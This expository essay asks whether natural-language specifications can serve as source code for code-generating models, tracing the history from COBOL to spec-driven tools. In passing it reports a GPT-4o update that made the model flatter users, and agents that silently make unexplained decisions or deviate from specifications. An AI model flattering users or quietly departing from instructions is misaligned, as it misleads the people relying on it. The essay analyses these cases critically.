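# Specifications as source code: can natural-language specifications reliably control code-generating models?

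## What it means to treat a specification as source code

In spec-driven development, a person writes a specification, or spec, that describes in ordinary language what a program must do, and an AI model then writes the program. Several companies released tools for this in 2025, though the idea is decades old. Some advocates argue that the specification has become the real source of the software, and that a machine can now regenerate the code at will. Whether they are right depends on how reliably a document in English can control what a model builds.

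A computer's processor runs numeric instructions that almost nobody writes by hand. Programmers instead write source code, which is text in a language such as C or Rust, with a strict grammar and a fixed meaning for each construct. A program called a compiler translates that text into a binary, the file of instructions that the processor runs. To change what the software does, programmers edit the source and compile again. They keep the source, review it and argue about it, and they treat the binary as disposable. People who call a specification "source code" are proposing that programmers treat code the way they now treat the binary, and mostly not read it.

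A code-generating model is a language model that writes program code from instructions. A coding agent is such a model that can also read a project's files, run commands and tests, and revise its work over many steps. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot are examples. A specification states what a program must do and how to tell whether it does it. The specification for a booking website might include the sentence "Customers who cancel a day before the booking get their money back." People can easily agree to that sentence in a meeting, but a developer or a model then has to turn it into code that issues or refuses refunds.

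Agents also read context files, which are standing instructions kept in a project's repository (the folder that holds its files and their history) under names such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Kearns (2026), in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*, says they typically cover where the relevant code lives, which commands to run, and what must be true before a change is complete. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, says a context file applies to every session in the codebase, while a specification matters only to tasks that create or change the functionality it describes. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that the model treats CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration", and directs anyone who must block an action to a separate mechanism that works regardless of what the model decides.

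### Grove's argument for keeping the specification

In his 2025 conference talk *The New Code*, Sean Grove argued that specifications are the thing worth keeping. Grove worked on alignment research (getting models to behave as people intend) at OpenAI. He said code accounts for 10 to 20 percent of the value a programmer brings, and the rest comes from what he called structured communication: finding out what users need, agreeing on goals, planning, and checking whether the result met them. The percentages are his impression, and he offered no measurement to support them.

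Grove's main complaint was about vibe coding, in which people describe what they want to a model and take the code it returns. They keep the generated code and delete the prompt, which Grove compared to shredding the source and then carefully putting the binary under version control. Programmers who write Rust instead keep the source and rebuild the binary whenever they need it.

The complaint rests on Grove's claim that code is "a lossy projection" of the specification. Decompiling a binary produces code without the comments or sensible variable names, so the reader has to infer what the author intended. Grove thinks people reading ordinary source code have to infer the team's goals in much the same way. Going from specification to code is easier than going from code to specification. Just as one program can be compiled for different families of processor, a sufficiently robust specification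 would let models produce the same product in TypeScript or Rust, along with its documentation, tutorials and even a podcast about it.

That a prompt records intentions which the code does not is hard to dispute, and it is a good reason to keep the prompt. But Grove also said that a written specification encodes all the requirements needed to generate the code, which is a much stronger claim. Information goes missing in the other direction too. A finished program contains a great many decisions that no prompt ever mentioned, and whoever deletes the code loses those. (Some critics hold that a specification detailed enough to contain them would already be code.)

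Grove's example was the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. It is a set of Markdown files, plain text with light formatting, so lawyers and product managers can contribute as well as engineers. Grove conceded that some nuances are very hard to express unambiguously. OpenAI therefore gave each clause an identifier and a file of difficult prompts, which it can use to check a model's answers. He also described an update to GPT-4o that made the model extremely flattering to users. The Model Spec already had a section against sycophancy, so people could point to it and call the behaviour a bug, and OpenAI rolled the update back.

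The Model Spec is an odd example of prose serving as source code, because nobody compiles it into a program. It influences the model largely through training. In one method that Grove described, a second model grades answers against the text, and the grades are used to adjust the first model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In the flattery incident, the model behaved wrongly even though the text was right. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls the document "an interface, not an implementation", meant primarily for human readers, and concedes that its production models do not yet fully reflect it.

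In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how often models comply with OpenAI's Model Spec. They used 596 short test conversations covering 225 points in the text and had a model grade each answer. GPT-4o complied on 72 percent, GPT-5 Thinking on 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87 percent. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the prompts are not weighted by importance and the older models were graded on policies that OpenAI wrote after training them. Still, GPT-5.4 Thinking failed about one test in eight, and few programmers would accept that error rate in a compiler.

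### How much authority the document gets

Software teams differ widely in how much authority they give their specifications. Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, tried three tools in September 2025 and sorted the ways teams use specifications into three levels, which Piskala (2026) later defined more fully in *Spec-Driven Development*. In spec-first work, the team writes the specification before any code, uses it for the current task, and may then discard it or let it go out of date. In spec-anchored work, the team keeps the specification for the life of the feature and changes it together with the code. Piskala recommends deriving tests from the specification and running them at every change, so that a test fails if the code doesn't match. In spec-as-source work, people edit only the specification, and a machine generates all the code.

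Only spec-as-source takes the phrase "source code" literally, and it is rare. Of Böckeler's three tools, only Tessl was exploring it. Each Tessl specification corresponded to one code file, which opened with a comment warning people not to edit it. Piskala points out that some fields have worked this way for years. Car engineers build control algorithms in Simulink, a graphical modelling tool, test them in simulation and generate C code that nobody edits by hand. Web developers generate parts of a server from OpenAPI, a structured format for describing the requests it accepts. But in both cases the input is a formal notation and the generator is a conventional program. These precedents show that engineers will stop editing generated code once they trust the generator, but they are weak evidence that a generator working from English can be trusted in the same way.

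The marketing tends to promise more than the tools deliver. When GitHub launched its toolkit Spec Kit in *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025), it announced that intent was replacing code as "the source of truth" because AI makes specifications executable. Böckeler noticed that Spec Kit opened a new branch, a separate line of changes, for every specification. That suggests each specification lasts only as long as one change request, and she classed the tool as spec-first.

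The tools have similar workflows. The agent turns a short request into a series of text files, then writes code from the last one. With Spec Kit, the developer describes what to build and why, and the agent expands this into spec.md. The developer then specifies technologies and constraints, and the agent writes plan.md. Next, the agent splits the plan into small tasks in tasks.md and carries them out. Another file, constitution.md, holds principles for the whole project, according to Microsoft's *Examine the GitHub Spec Kit*. Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, uses requirements.md, design.md and tasks.md. Fission-AI's *OpenSpec* starts with proposal.md, which gives the reasons for a change, and adds requirements, a design and a task list. When the work is done, OpenSpec merges the changed requirements into a permanent library of specifications in the repository, which Y Combinator describes as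 living documentation for agents and people. This makes OpenSpec spec-anchored in Böckeler's scheme, at least in design.

In all three tools the agent writes most of this text. When Böckeler asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it produced four "user stories" with sixteen acceptance criteria, the conditions that finished work has to meet. Kiro now also offers a mode called Quick Spec, which generates all three files in one pass, without an approval step. A developer who uses it may write only one sentence. The model interprets that sentence to write the specification, which is supposed to be the source, and then interprets the specification to write the code. GitHub tells developers to verify the output of each phase before moving on, and the result depends heavily on whether they do. Böckeler found Spec Kit's many files repetitive and tedious, and said she would rather review code.

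### Where the comparison with a compiler holds and where it breaks

Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, gives an exact account of what a compiler owes its input. Leroy's project, Compcert, is a compiler for a large subset of C, with a machine-checked proof that it preserves the meaning of programs. Let S be the source program, T the translated one, and B any behaviour that an observer could see, such as a sequence of outputs. Write S ⇓ B for "S can show behaviour B". The guarantee is then:

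If S never performs an undefined operation, then for every B, T ⇓ B implies S ⇓ B.

The translated program does only what the source program allows. If the compiler cannot produce such a translation, it must report an error.

This definition is less strict than people tend to assume when they invoke compilers in arguments about AI. It allows a compiler to make choices. For example, the rules of C permit several orders for evaluating the parts of an expression, and the compiler picks one. Ordinary compilers, which come with no proof of correctness, also violate the definition occasionally, and Leroy notes that bugs slip through despite intensive testing. So making choices or occasional mistakes does not by itself disqualify a model.

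The comparison also holds as a description of progress in programming. Each move to a higher-level language has given programmers less control over details in exchange for less work, and a move to prose gives up more control. *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, a blog essay defending the analogy, claims little beyond this. It presents natural language as another large step up in abstraction, and responds to the objection that LLMs are unpredictable by pointing out that engineers have always built systems from unreliable components. They have, but they know what each component is supposed to do.

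Another essay, *Nondeterminism's not the problem*, states, "Programming languages have semantics; prompts don't." Semantics are the rules that fix what each construct in a language means. Java's fill an 892-page book, so a programmer who suspects a compiler error can look up the rule and check whether the compiler or the program is wrong, but English has no equivalent. The essay therefore argues that even if a model always returned the same code for the same prompt, people would still have to review the code, because nothing fixes what the prompt meant.

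GitHub illustrates the problem with the request "add photo sharing to my app", which leaves a model to guess at potentially thousands of unstated requirements. Piskala's improved version specifies the file types (JPEG or PNG), a 10 MB limit, where photos are stored, who may delete them and their size after resizing, but not who may view them. A compiler stops with an error when a program is syntactically incomplete, but a model will usually write an app from either version of the request and fill in the missing requirements itself.

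The security firm Trail of Bits, in *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), tried to remove ambiguity from the input by asking three leading models to translate into Python a C function that adds one to a number. All three gave the same answer, which the firm counts as a change of meaning. When the number is already the largest that C's integer type can hold, C leaves the result undefined, whereas Python returns a larger number. By Leroy's standard, though, the models did nothing wrong, since the guarantee covers only programs that avoid undefined operations. As Trail of Bits also observes, the translation may have lost the original programmer's reliance on whatever one particular compiler did at that limit. The C code never contained that fact, so no translator could have recovered it from the code, and the example is better evidence about missing input than about faulty translation.

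A model needs strict checks before programmers can rely on it as they rely on a compiler. In *Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026), programmers write mathematical constraints, and the system accepts the model's code only with proofs that the code meets them and that no two different outputs could satisfy them for the same input. The paper argues that under these conditions programmers almost never need to read the code. A verifier cannot prove that code meets a specification written in English.

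### What would count as reliable control

A good compiler provides determinacy, compliance and repeatability together, so few programmers ever need to distinguish them. With a prose specification, one can easily hold without the others, so it helps to ask about each separately.

Determinacy is how fully a specification settles the behaviours its author cares about. It is a property of the document, so a reader can examine it before any model is involved. Leaving out a button's colour does not make a specification less determinate if the author does not mind which colour the model picks.

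Compliance is how closely the generated code, and the process that produced it, follow the specification. The definition includes process because specifications often include instructions on how to work as well as what to build. Böckeler watched an agent in Spec Kit research the existing code and write notes on the classes it found. The agent then treated those notes as a new specification and generated all the classes a second time. The GPT-4o episode was also a compliance failure, and nobody found the clause involved unclear.

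Repeatability is whether the same text produces the same relevant behaviour on another run or with another model. The code may differ, just as two compilers may turn one program into different binaries. Repeatability does not prove determinacy, since the three Python translations agreed perfectly on a point that the input had left open. The two are still connected. When Böckeler generated code several times from one Tessl specification, the results varied, and she reduced the variation by making the text more and more specific.

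For the booking site, determinacy means that the sentence "Customers who cancel a day before the booking get their money back" is enough on its own to determine every refund the owner would care about. Compliance means that the finished site pays the customers whom the sentence entitles to a refund. Repeatability means that the same customers still get their money back if the owner deletes the code and has a newer model write it again next month.

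## Earlier attempts to program by specification

Programmers have tried to generate programs from specifications since the 1940s. Some attempts worked so well that people began calling the input code rather than a specification. Others produced promising demonstrations but no practical tool. Many of the objections critics raised at the time do not depend on how capable the machine is.

The goal of having a computer find a program that meets a person's written specification was usually called automatic programming. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, traced the idea to a paper that Saul Gorn wrote in the 1940s. At the time, programmers punched instructions into paper tape by hand. Gorn proposed that they write short codes such as CLA instead and let the computer punch the holes. Later the term meant translating Fortran or Algol into machine instructions. Parnas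 therefore called automatic programming "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than programmers had at the time.

Explaining his resignation from a panel on computing for the US missile-defence programme, the software researcher Parnas doubted that the next round of automatic programming would be any different from earlier ones. He argued that writing a specification is already programming if it describes an algorithm, meaning the steps of a solution. If it describes only the desired result, the resulting program is usually "woefully inefficient".

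### Programs that read like English

In the mid-1950s Grace Hopper's group at Remington Rand designed FLOW-MATIC for companies that processed business records on the UNIVAC computer and had little use for algebraic notation. A FLOW-MATIC program was a numbered list of operations in English words. To match an inventory with a price list, a programmer wrote COMPARE PRODUCT-NO (A) WITH PRODUCT-NO (B), then named the operation to go to if the first number was greater and the one to go to if they were equal. A compiler translated each operation into machine instructions. In 1959 a committee of computer makers and users, backed by the US Department of Defense, designed COBOL, which adopted much of this style in statements such as MULTIPLY HOURS BY RATE GIVING GROSS-PAY.

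COBOL gave businesses programs that they could move between different manufacturers' computers, and an accountant could read a line like that one without training. Some supporters hoped that managers would read whole programs, or even write them, but that mostly didn't happen. Although COBOL used English words, its compiler accepted only a small set of sentence forms, each with a fixed meaning, and one misplaced full stop could change which statements an IF controlled. COBOL users still had to work out every step in order, so by Parnas's test they were programming.

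The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought a programming language's resemblance to English could do harm. He was commenting on MIRFAC, an early-1960s compiler that accepted standard mathematical notation and plain English. He warned that someone who understands the problem but not programming will see familiar words and "in all probability, be satisfied if he recognizes the problem". The owner of a booking website could similarly approve the sentence "Customers who cancel a day before the booking get their money back" without asking whether "a day" means 24 hours or the previous calendar date.

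In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, Dijkstra (1979) argued against the proposal that people should instruct computers in their native language. Its supporters reasoned that a more complicated machine would leave less work for people. Dijkstra replied that communicating across an interface is also work, so changing the interface can increase the work on both sides. He cited the history of mathematics, which he said stalled while scholars argued in words and pictures and advanced again once Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole introduced symbols. He argued that the steps in a formal text need to satisfy only a few simple rules, and that these rules exclude a great deal of nonsense that is almost unavoidable in ordinary language. He wrote that the naturalness of a native language is the ease with which people can use it to make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

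The history is suggestive at best, because mathematicians needed symbols largely to calculate with them, and few people calculate with a specification. The point about hidden nonsense is harder to dismiss because it concerns the author, not the machine. If two sentences in a specification contradict each other and the author hasn't noticed, even a perfect reader can't tell which one to follow. Gabriella Gonzalez quotes the essay to argue against today's coding agents in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026).

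### Automatic programming as a research field

Robert Balzer's group at the University of Southern California wanted people to keep writing specifications informally. In *Informality in Program Specifications* (1977), Balzer, Goldman and Wile reported on their study of many real software specifications in English. They found that these differed from formal specifications mainly in that writers left descriptions partial and readers completed them from the context.

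The group built a prototype that did the same. When a phrase was incomplete, the program looked for completions that fitted the rest of the text. If there were none, the phrase was inconsistent with its context. If there was exactly one, the program adopted it, and if there were several, it asked the user. It also recorded its assumptions. The output was a formal specification that a computer could run, so users could try out the behaviour before anybody worked on speed. To change the system later, they would edit the informal text and transform it again, which is very nearly spec-as-source.

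Balzer and colleagues' prototype handled two examples from real specification manuals, both far smaller and simpler than a whole specification. New examples kept exposing new problems, which the researchers addressed by adding capabilities. They acknowledged that the results were preliminary and that everything depended on whether a machine could interpret informal text correctly.

*A 15 Year Perspective on Automatic Programming* (Balzer, 1985) describes a plan in which a user would write a formal specification in Gist, a language that Balzer's group had designed, and run it to check whether it behaved as intended. A programmer would then choose a series of transformations, which the computer would apply and record, turning the specification into efficient code step by step. To maintain the program, people would change the specification and replay the record. Gist let users refer to past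 events and put general constraints on a system's behaviour, as people do in English. Those features made it hard to compile, and when *Approaches to Automatic Programming* (Rich and Waters, 1992) surveyed the field, nobody had yet completed a Gist compiler.

Other groups treated the specification as a theorem and tried to extract a program from its proof, but the search for a proof became unmanageable for programs of realistic size. A third approach was to infer programs from examples of their behaviour, but the number of possible generalisations grew much faster than the complexity of the examples.

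Charles Rich and Richard Waters, who ran the Programmer's Apprentice project at MIT, argued from *Automatic Programming* (1988) onward that the popular picture of automatic programming was a set of myths. In what they called the "cocktail party" version, end users who know only their own business write a brief requirement, a system that knows only programming returns an efficient program, and nobody programs any more. Such a system would have to serve end users directly, work in every field and need no human help. Rich and Waters thought that no system could do all three and that every real project gave one up.

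Their reason is that people can be brief only with a listener who knows the subject well enough to fill in what they leave out. In their example, a manager at a large company asks for a new accounting system in a few vague lines. An accounting expert expands these into detailed requirements, a systems analyst turns the requirements into a specification, and a programmer writes the code. Accounting knowledge matters most at the start of this chain and programming knowledge at the end, but even the programmer has to know some accounting. In *A Perspective on Automatic Programming*, Barstow had similarly concluded from studying software that interprets oil well measurements that knowledge of the task seemed at least as important as skill in deduction or programming.

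Rich and Waters also argued that no requirement can be complete. A simple requirement for a cash machine might be that it should take a card and a password, ask for an account and an amount, and pay out. A complete requirement would add the layout of every screen, protection against fraud inside the bank, and the response to every possible failure of the machine, the telephone line and the central computer. Even contracts, to which requirements are sometimes compared, work only when both sides act in good faith, because a determined cheat can always follow the wording while defeating its purpose. They concluded that an automatic programming system should make reasonable assumptions about whatever the text leaves out, and explain them so that users can correct them.

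They expected programming to survive. With spreadsheets, office workers no longer had to wait for programmers, but maintaining a complicated spreadsheet over several years was much like maintaining a program.

### Forms, diagrams and models

Software companies meanwhile sold less ambitious tools. Fourth-generation languages, which spread through business computing in the late 1970s and the 1980s, let a user request a report in a few lines that named a file, the figures to total and how to group them. The product supplied the loops, page breaks and database access. With screen painters, the user drew a data-entry form, and a generator wrote the code to display it and reach the database. These tools worked well for reports and forms, but a company's more unusual business rules did not fit the built-in patterns. Developers had to write ordinary procedural code for those, often in a language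 that only one vendor supported.

With computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools, analysts drew diagrams of a business's data and processes, which the tools stored and checked for consistency. The more advanced tools also generated COBOL programs and database definitions. But a box labeled "calculate refund" doesn't specify how to calculate one, so analysts had to write out the logic of each process in a detailed notation. They were still programming, as Parnas said they would be. Simpler tools generated an outline of the code that programmers completed by hand, after which the diagrams and the code could stop matching.

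Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers and their operating system, explained in *No Silver Bullet* (1987) why diagrams are a poor fit for software. A floor plan works because a building occupies space, he argued, while software has no natural shape. Its control flow, data flow and dependencies between parts each form a different graph, so any one drawing leaves most of them out.

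The next attempt was model-driven architecture, which the Object Management Group, an industry consortium, launched in 2001. It was based on the Unified Modeling Language (UML), the group's standard set of software diagrams. Developers would draw a model that did not depend on any particular technology. A tool would transform it into a second model for a specific platform, such as Java servers, and then into code. When that platform fell out of use, the company would keep the first model and generate code for a new one. A related approach, Executable UML, added a small "action language" to the diagrams so that a tool could generate the whole program.

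Tornhill, in *A Blast from the Past*, describes using UML at two companies early in his career. At first, developers sketched a design in UML and walked their colleagues through it before coding. This was slow, but the designs usually worked and the diagrams helped newcomers find their way around. Then vendors persuaded people to generate all the code from the diagrams. The diagrams now had to include every detail, and they became too bloated for anyone to understand. The vendors' tools also lacked the build pipelines, command-line utilities and other aids that programmers rely on, and he compares working in them to coding in Microsoft Word. This is one developer's recollection, but it shows how a specification can stop being useful to people as it becomes complete enough to generate code from.

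### Specifications that did replace code

SQL, the standard language for querying databases, began at IBM in 1974 and is probably the most successful specification language. The owner of the booking site could write SELECT customer FROM bookings WHERE status = 'cancelled' without saying how to find those customers. The database system works out several plans, such as reading the whole table or using an index, estimates how much work each would take and runs the one that takes the least. So specifying only the result need not produce a slow program, which was Parnas's fear. SQL avoids that problem because queries reduce to a few operations on tables, and known laws let the system rearrange those operations without changing the answer.

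Parser generators had a similar success. A parser is the part of a compiler that works out the grammatical structure of a program. With Yacc, which Stephen Johnson wrote at Bell Labs in the 1970s, a programmer writes the grammar as a list of rules, and Yacc turns them into tables that drive a parser. If the rules leave it unclear how to read some input, Yacc reports a conflict and applies a default described in its manual, so the programmer knows there is a gap and how Yacc has filled it. The grammar covers only structure, so programmers write fragments of C to specify what the parser should do with each construct.

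Simulink works for control algorithms, as car makers have found, and interface descriptions work for communication between programs. In Protocol Buffers, a format from Google, a developer lists the fields of each message and a generator writes the code that packs and unpacks them in several programming languages. Piskala describes a financial-services company whose programs kept failing when it deployed them together, because its teams had made different assumptions about one another's programs. The company required teams to write an OpenAPI description first and let the users of each service comment on it before coding began. Integration then took 75 percent less time. Some of that gain must have come from the discussion, since teams can agree on an interface without a generator. An interface description leaves out most of what a program does. It can specify that a cancellation request contains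 a booking number and returns an amount of money, but not how to calculate the amount.

Brooks knew of such exceptions and named generators for sorting programs and for solving differential equations. In both cases, a few parameters describe the problem, a library of solutions exists, and experts have worked out rules for choosing among them. He could not see how to extend this approach to ordinary software, where these conditions are rare. Each successful language also has two advantages that English lacks. It limits what its users can ask for, and the builders of its generator decided in advance what every legal request means.

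### Whether the specification can come first

*No Silver Bullet* also contains the best-known argument that no tool can remove most of the work. Brooks separated the accidental difficulties of software, which come from the tools of the day, from the essential ones, which lie in the concepts. High-level languages had removed much accidental difficulty, and most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. But he thought the hard part is "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it."

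If a share *a* of the work is accidental, a tool that eliminates all of it makes a team faster by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*), so a tenfold gain requires *a* to be 0.9. Brooks believed the share was much lower, but he had no measurement of it. He was more certain that clients do not know what they want, usually do not know which questions need answers, and cannot specify a modern product completely and correctly before trying some versions of it. He recommended building prototypes and growing the software in small steps, and he regarded much of programming as "the debugging of the specification".

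In *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, Swartout and Balzer (1982) argued that even if a client knows exactly what to ask for, a team cannot finish the specification before starting the implementation. One reason is that the available technology sometimes forces a change. A specification may call for an unlimited stack, a list that grows and shrinks at one end, but a programmer who stores it in a fixed block of memory limits its size, and the specification has to mention that limit. The other reason is that an implementation sometimes suggests something better. Programmers who reuse an existing search routine in a text editor may find that it supports wildcards and decide that the editor should offer them. Balzer had spent years trying to generate programs from specifications, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

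Another dispute concerned whether a specification should be executable. In *Specifications are not (necessarily) executable* (1989), Ian Hayes and Cliff Jones argued that people who must write something a computer can execute end up describing a method when they should describe a result. For example, one can define a sorted list as the same items in ascending order without choosing a sorting method. Norbert Fuchs answered in *Specifications are (preferably) executable* (1992). He rewrote their examples in a logic language that a computer could run, and said that they stayed about as abstract as before. Users could then see the consequences of a specification at once, and might find mistakes that would go unnoticed if it could not be run.

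An example from Rich and Waters supports both sides. They specified, in several notations, a function that reads a piece of text and returns the value of the octal (base-eight) number in it, or −1 if there isn't one. Their two-sentence English version does not say whether the number may have a sign or what happens if it is too big for the computer to store. A version in formal logic is precise and favours no particular method, but a reader has trouble seeing that it describes octal numbers. A version in SETL, a very high-level programming language, can be run, and this settles the question of size because a number too big to store causes an overflow. Hayes and Jones would object that executability forced a decision that the author may never have considered. Fuchs could reply that the author can now discover that decision by running the function on a huge number.

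Jack Reeves went further in *What Is Software Design?* (1992), arguing that the source code is the design. Other engineers produce drawings and hand them to a factory or a building crew. In software, Reeves said, the compiler does the building, and construction costs almost nothing. Programming, testing and debugging are all design work, and the code is the only document detailed enough to build from. Grove takes the opposite position, that code is a lossy projection of the specification. But by Reeves's reasoning, an English specification would count as the design if a machine could build from it without making any further design decisions, so the disagreement depends on how many of those decisions the specification leaves to the machine.

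In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), Peter Naur argued that neither document holds what matters most, which is the theory programmers develop of their program. By this he meant their understanding of how the program relates to the world, why each part is as it is, and how to fit in a change. His main example was a group that had to extend another group's compiler. The second group had the full program text, extensive documentation and advice from the first. In several important cases, it still proposed additions that would have spoiled the compiler's structure, and the first group saw at once how to get the same result within that structure. Naur concluded that nobody can revive a program's theory from documents alone. One compiler is weak evidence for such a general claim, though most people who have inherited a large program will recognise the experience. If Naur was right, keeping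 the specification preserves more than keeping only the code, but less than Grove hoped.

### What changes when the machine can guess

Most earlier generators either rejected incomplete input or expanded it by fixed rules. Language models accept incomplete prose and fill in what is missing. Balzer's 1977 prototype did this within narrow limits, but no system in practical use did.

Some of the old objections are therefore weaker now. In 1992 Rich and Waters considered conversation in natural language far beyond artificial intelligence, and saw no hint that a machine could be an expert in every field. Models have since learned a good deal about accounting, cash machines and refunds from their training text, so a brief request can now get a sensible answer, and one system can serve end users in many fields. Parnas's worry about efficiency mostly no longer applies either, because a model given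 a description of a result writes the sort of code a programmer would write. Dijkstra suspected that machines "to be programmed in our native tongues" would be as difficult to make as to use. Companies have since made such machines, but how difficult they are to use is still in question.

Parnas also observed that people make mistakes in specifications of results as well as in algorithms. A better generator does not correct those mistakes, and may make the wrong program more convincing. His remark that automatic programming was a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language applies less well to code-generating models. English prose lacks the fixed rules of meaning that every language on his list had, so writing a specification for a model is not programming in a new language.

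Brooks assumed that a tool could take over expressing decisions while people went on making them. A model that fills in a missing refund rule has made one of the decisions he called essential. This may save far more time than he calculated a tool could, and it does no harm if the choice is good, but the website's owner may not know that a choice was made. Rich and Waters wanted a system to guess in good faith and explain its guesses, and Balzer's prototype recorded its assumptions and asked about ambiguities it could not resolve. A model that silently returns a finished website makes guesses without explaining them.

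A model's fluent guesses do not answer the arguments of Swartout and Balzer or of Naur. Implementation will still reveal limits and opportunities that the specification's writers did not foresee, and somebody has to decide whether to add them to the specification. Naur had no reason to ask whether anyone still holds a theory of the program when a model wrote it and few people read it.

### The comparison with waterfall

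Tools that produce requirements, then a design, then tasks, then code remind many developers of the waterfall method, in which a team completes each stage before starting the next. Waterfall has a bad reputation because teams that used it tended to discover their mistakes late, when users first saw the product.

Tornhill thinks that spec-driven development may repeat the old failure, but he does not blame waterfall thinking, and he accepts that many people using spec-driven development work in small cycles. He objects to spec-as-source, which he sees as an old managers' dream in which senior people write the specification and someone else does the supposedly simple work of implementing it. An agent now does the work given in the 1990s to a team of coders who were told little about the project.

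His main objection is that people learn what a problem requires by coding a solution, trying it and changing it. He cites Robert Glass's claim that a problem 10 percent more complex needs a solution 100 percent more complex, and infers that each written requirement brings tens of unwritten ones. The ratio is a rule of thumb, but the octal function suggests that the effect is real, since its two-sentence description leaves at least three questions open. A team that leaves such questions to the agent later has to reconstruct what the agent decided, as people do with old code that nobody understands. A team that tries to answer them in the specification needs answers it does not have yet, and the document becomes long, hard to check and no longer useful as an overview, as happened with the UML diagrams.

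Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services who has written for the blog of Amazon's Kiro, responds in *Spec Driven Development isn't Waterfall*, though he is answering a common view rather than Tornhill in particular. He agrees that software development is iterative and that teams discover many requirements only when users react to a product. He describes a cycle in which people write part of a specification, an agent implements it, and people then revise the specification. Agile teams already follow this cycle, except that they edit the code instead of the specification, and he expects it to run much faster with AI. He argues that both strict waterfall and critiques such as Dijkstra's fail to account for how much of a specification emerges through feedback.

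Brooker reports, without giving figures, that speed has improved most on teams whose agents can work alone for long periods, because a specification gives an agent a map of the whole task. He regards conflicts between requirements as unavoidable in any real specification, and people still have to settle them.

This answers the charge of waterfall, but it only partly answers Tornhill's objection, which was a different one. Brooker expects people to learn from running software, whereas Tornhill expects them to learn from writing it, and people learn different things from each. If the booking site refunds the wrong customers, somebody will complain within days, and the owner can correct the sentence in the specification. If the agent has stored bookings in a way that makes group bookings impossible, no user will notice until the owner asks for group bookings, and by then a lot may depend on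 the mistake.

Berry and Wing (1984) offered an explanation of good software that bears on both positions. They compared two methods that had worked well, writing a specification before implementing and building a prototype first. In both, the implementers were thinking carefully about the problem for the second time, and Berry and Wing proposed that this second pass might matter more than the specification or the prototype. In spec-driven development, the agent makes the second pass. People make one only if they return to the specification after seeing the result, as Brooker recommends, and think about it as hard as they did the first time.

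## Deciding how much the specification must say

In March 2026 the Haskell programmer Gabriella Gonzalez argued on her blog, Haskell for all, that a specification precise enough to generate a working program has become code. If she is right, people who adopt spec-as-source still have to write the program, but in a language with worse tools. Other people have built working programs from much shorter documents, though. Whether a short document is enough depends mostly on how well the model can fill in what the author left out.

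Gonzalez blames the enthusiasm for specifications on two misconceptions: that specifications are simpler than the code they describe, and that writing them is always more thoughtful than writing code. Companies that hope to turn engineers into managers of agents rely on the first, because the plan saves money only if specifying the work costs less than doing it. Advocates use the second to reassure people who expect agents to produce unmaintainable programs.

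### OpenAI's Symphony

Her example is Symphony, a program that OpenAI published mainly as a specification. Symphony watches a team's task board, starts a coding agent in a separate folder for each open task, and restarts agents that crash or stall. OpenAI suggests that readers ask a coding agent to build Symphony from the specification, SPEC.md, in a language of their choice.

Much of SPEC.md reads like a program. It lists fourteen fields that Symphony must record about each agent session, most of them with a data type, which amounts to a database schema in bullet points. The start-up routine appears as pseudocode, a program in no particular language. One section, labelled as intentionally redundant, repeats the configuration settings so that an agent can implement them quickly. The wait before retrying a failed task, in milliseconds, follows a formula:

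delay = min(10000 × 2^(attempt − 1), maximum delay)

The first retry comes after 10 seconds, and the delay doubles with each retry until the sixth, when it is capped at the default maximum of 300 seconds. Gonzalez calls it disingenuous to market a document like this as a substitute for code.

SPEC.md is about one sixth as long as OpenAI's own Elixir implementation. Gonzalez already considers that long. If OpenAI added detail to make the results more reliable, she expects the specification would end up like the map in Borges's story, which grew as large as the empire it showed. But SPEC.md is still much shorter than the implementation, which fits poorly with her claim that specifications are no simpler than code.

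A specification can be precise in plain English. "Wait ten seconds before the first retry, then double the wait each time, up to five minutes" gives the same delays as the formula. SPEC.md also has a less precise version in its list of goals, which specifies only "exponential backoff" (waits that grow by a constant factor). That would have been enough for an author who didn't care about the exact waits.

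Gonzalez followed OpenAI's suggestion and asked Claude Code to build Symphony in Haskell. The result did not work, and she had to prompt Claude Code to fix several bugs. Once the error messages stopped, she gave Symphony the sample task of creating a blank repository. The agent that Symphony started ran silently and made no progress.

*An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) reports better results. OpenAI's agent Codex reportedly built the Elixir version in one shot and later succeeded in TypeScript, Go, Rust, Java and Python, though the paper doesn't explain what counted as success. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock used the extra versions to find ambiguities and simplify the system, so they were improving the specification as they went.

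One failed build refutes the claim that any agent can build Symphony from SPEC.md in any language, but we can infer very little from it about how often builds fail. Even if 95 percent of builds worked, one person in twenty would have a failed build like Gonzalez's. OpenAI's six successes are weak evidence too, since six in a row would happen about one time in twenty even if only 61 percent of builds worked.

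Gonzalez's trial also doesn't show what caused the bugs. The specification may not have determined what the code should do, or the agent may have failed to follow it. Only the first would mean that the specification needed more detail. Gonzalez published the code and the history of her fixes, so someone could sort the bugs by cause. When people tell her that a more popular language would have gone better, she answers that an agent that struggles with Haskell can't generalise reliably beyond its training data, which may be true but is a criticism of the agent rather than the specification.

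She also points to YAML, a common format for configuration files. Its specification is extremely detailed and comes with a test suite, yet most programs that read YAML don't fully conform to it. People wrote most of those programs, so the example suggests that detail doesn't guarantee compliance, whether a person or a model writes the code.

Her point about thoughtfulness is harder to test. She argues that companies adopt specifications to save time, and that people in a hurry write text that looks like a specification but has no coherent idea behind it. Parts of SPEC.md seem AI-written to her. Her worry is reasonable, since agents write most of the text in tools such as Kiro and Spec Kit, but a team that isn't in a hurry can avoid the problem.

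### Short specifications that worked

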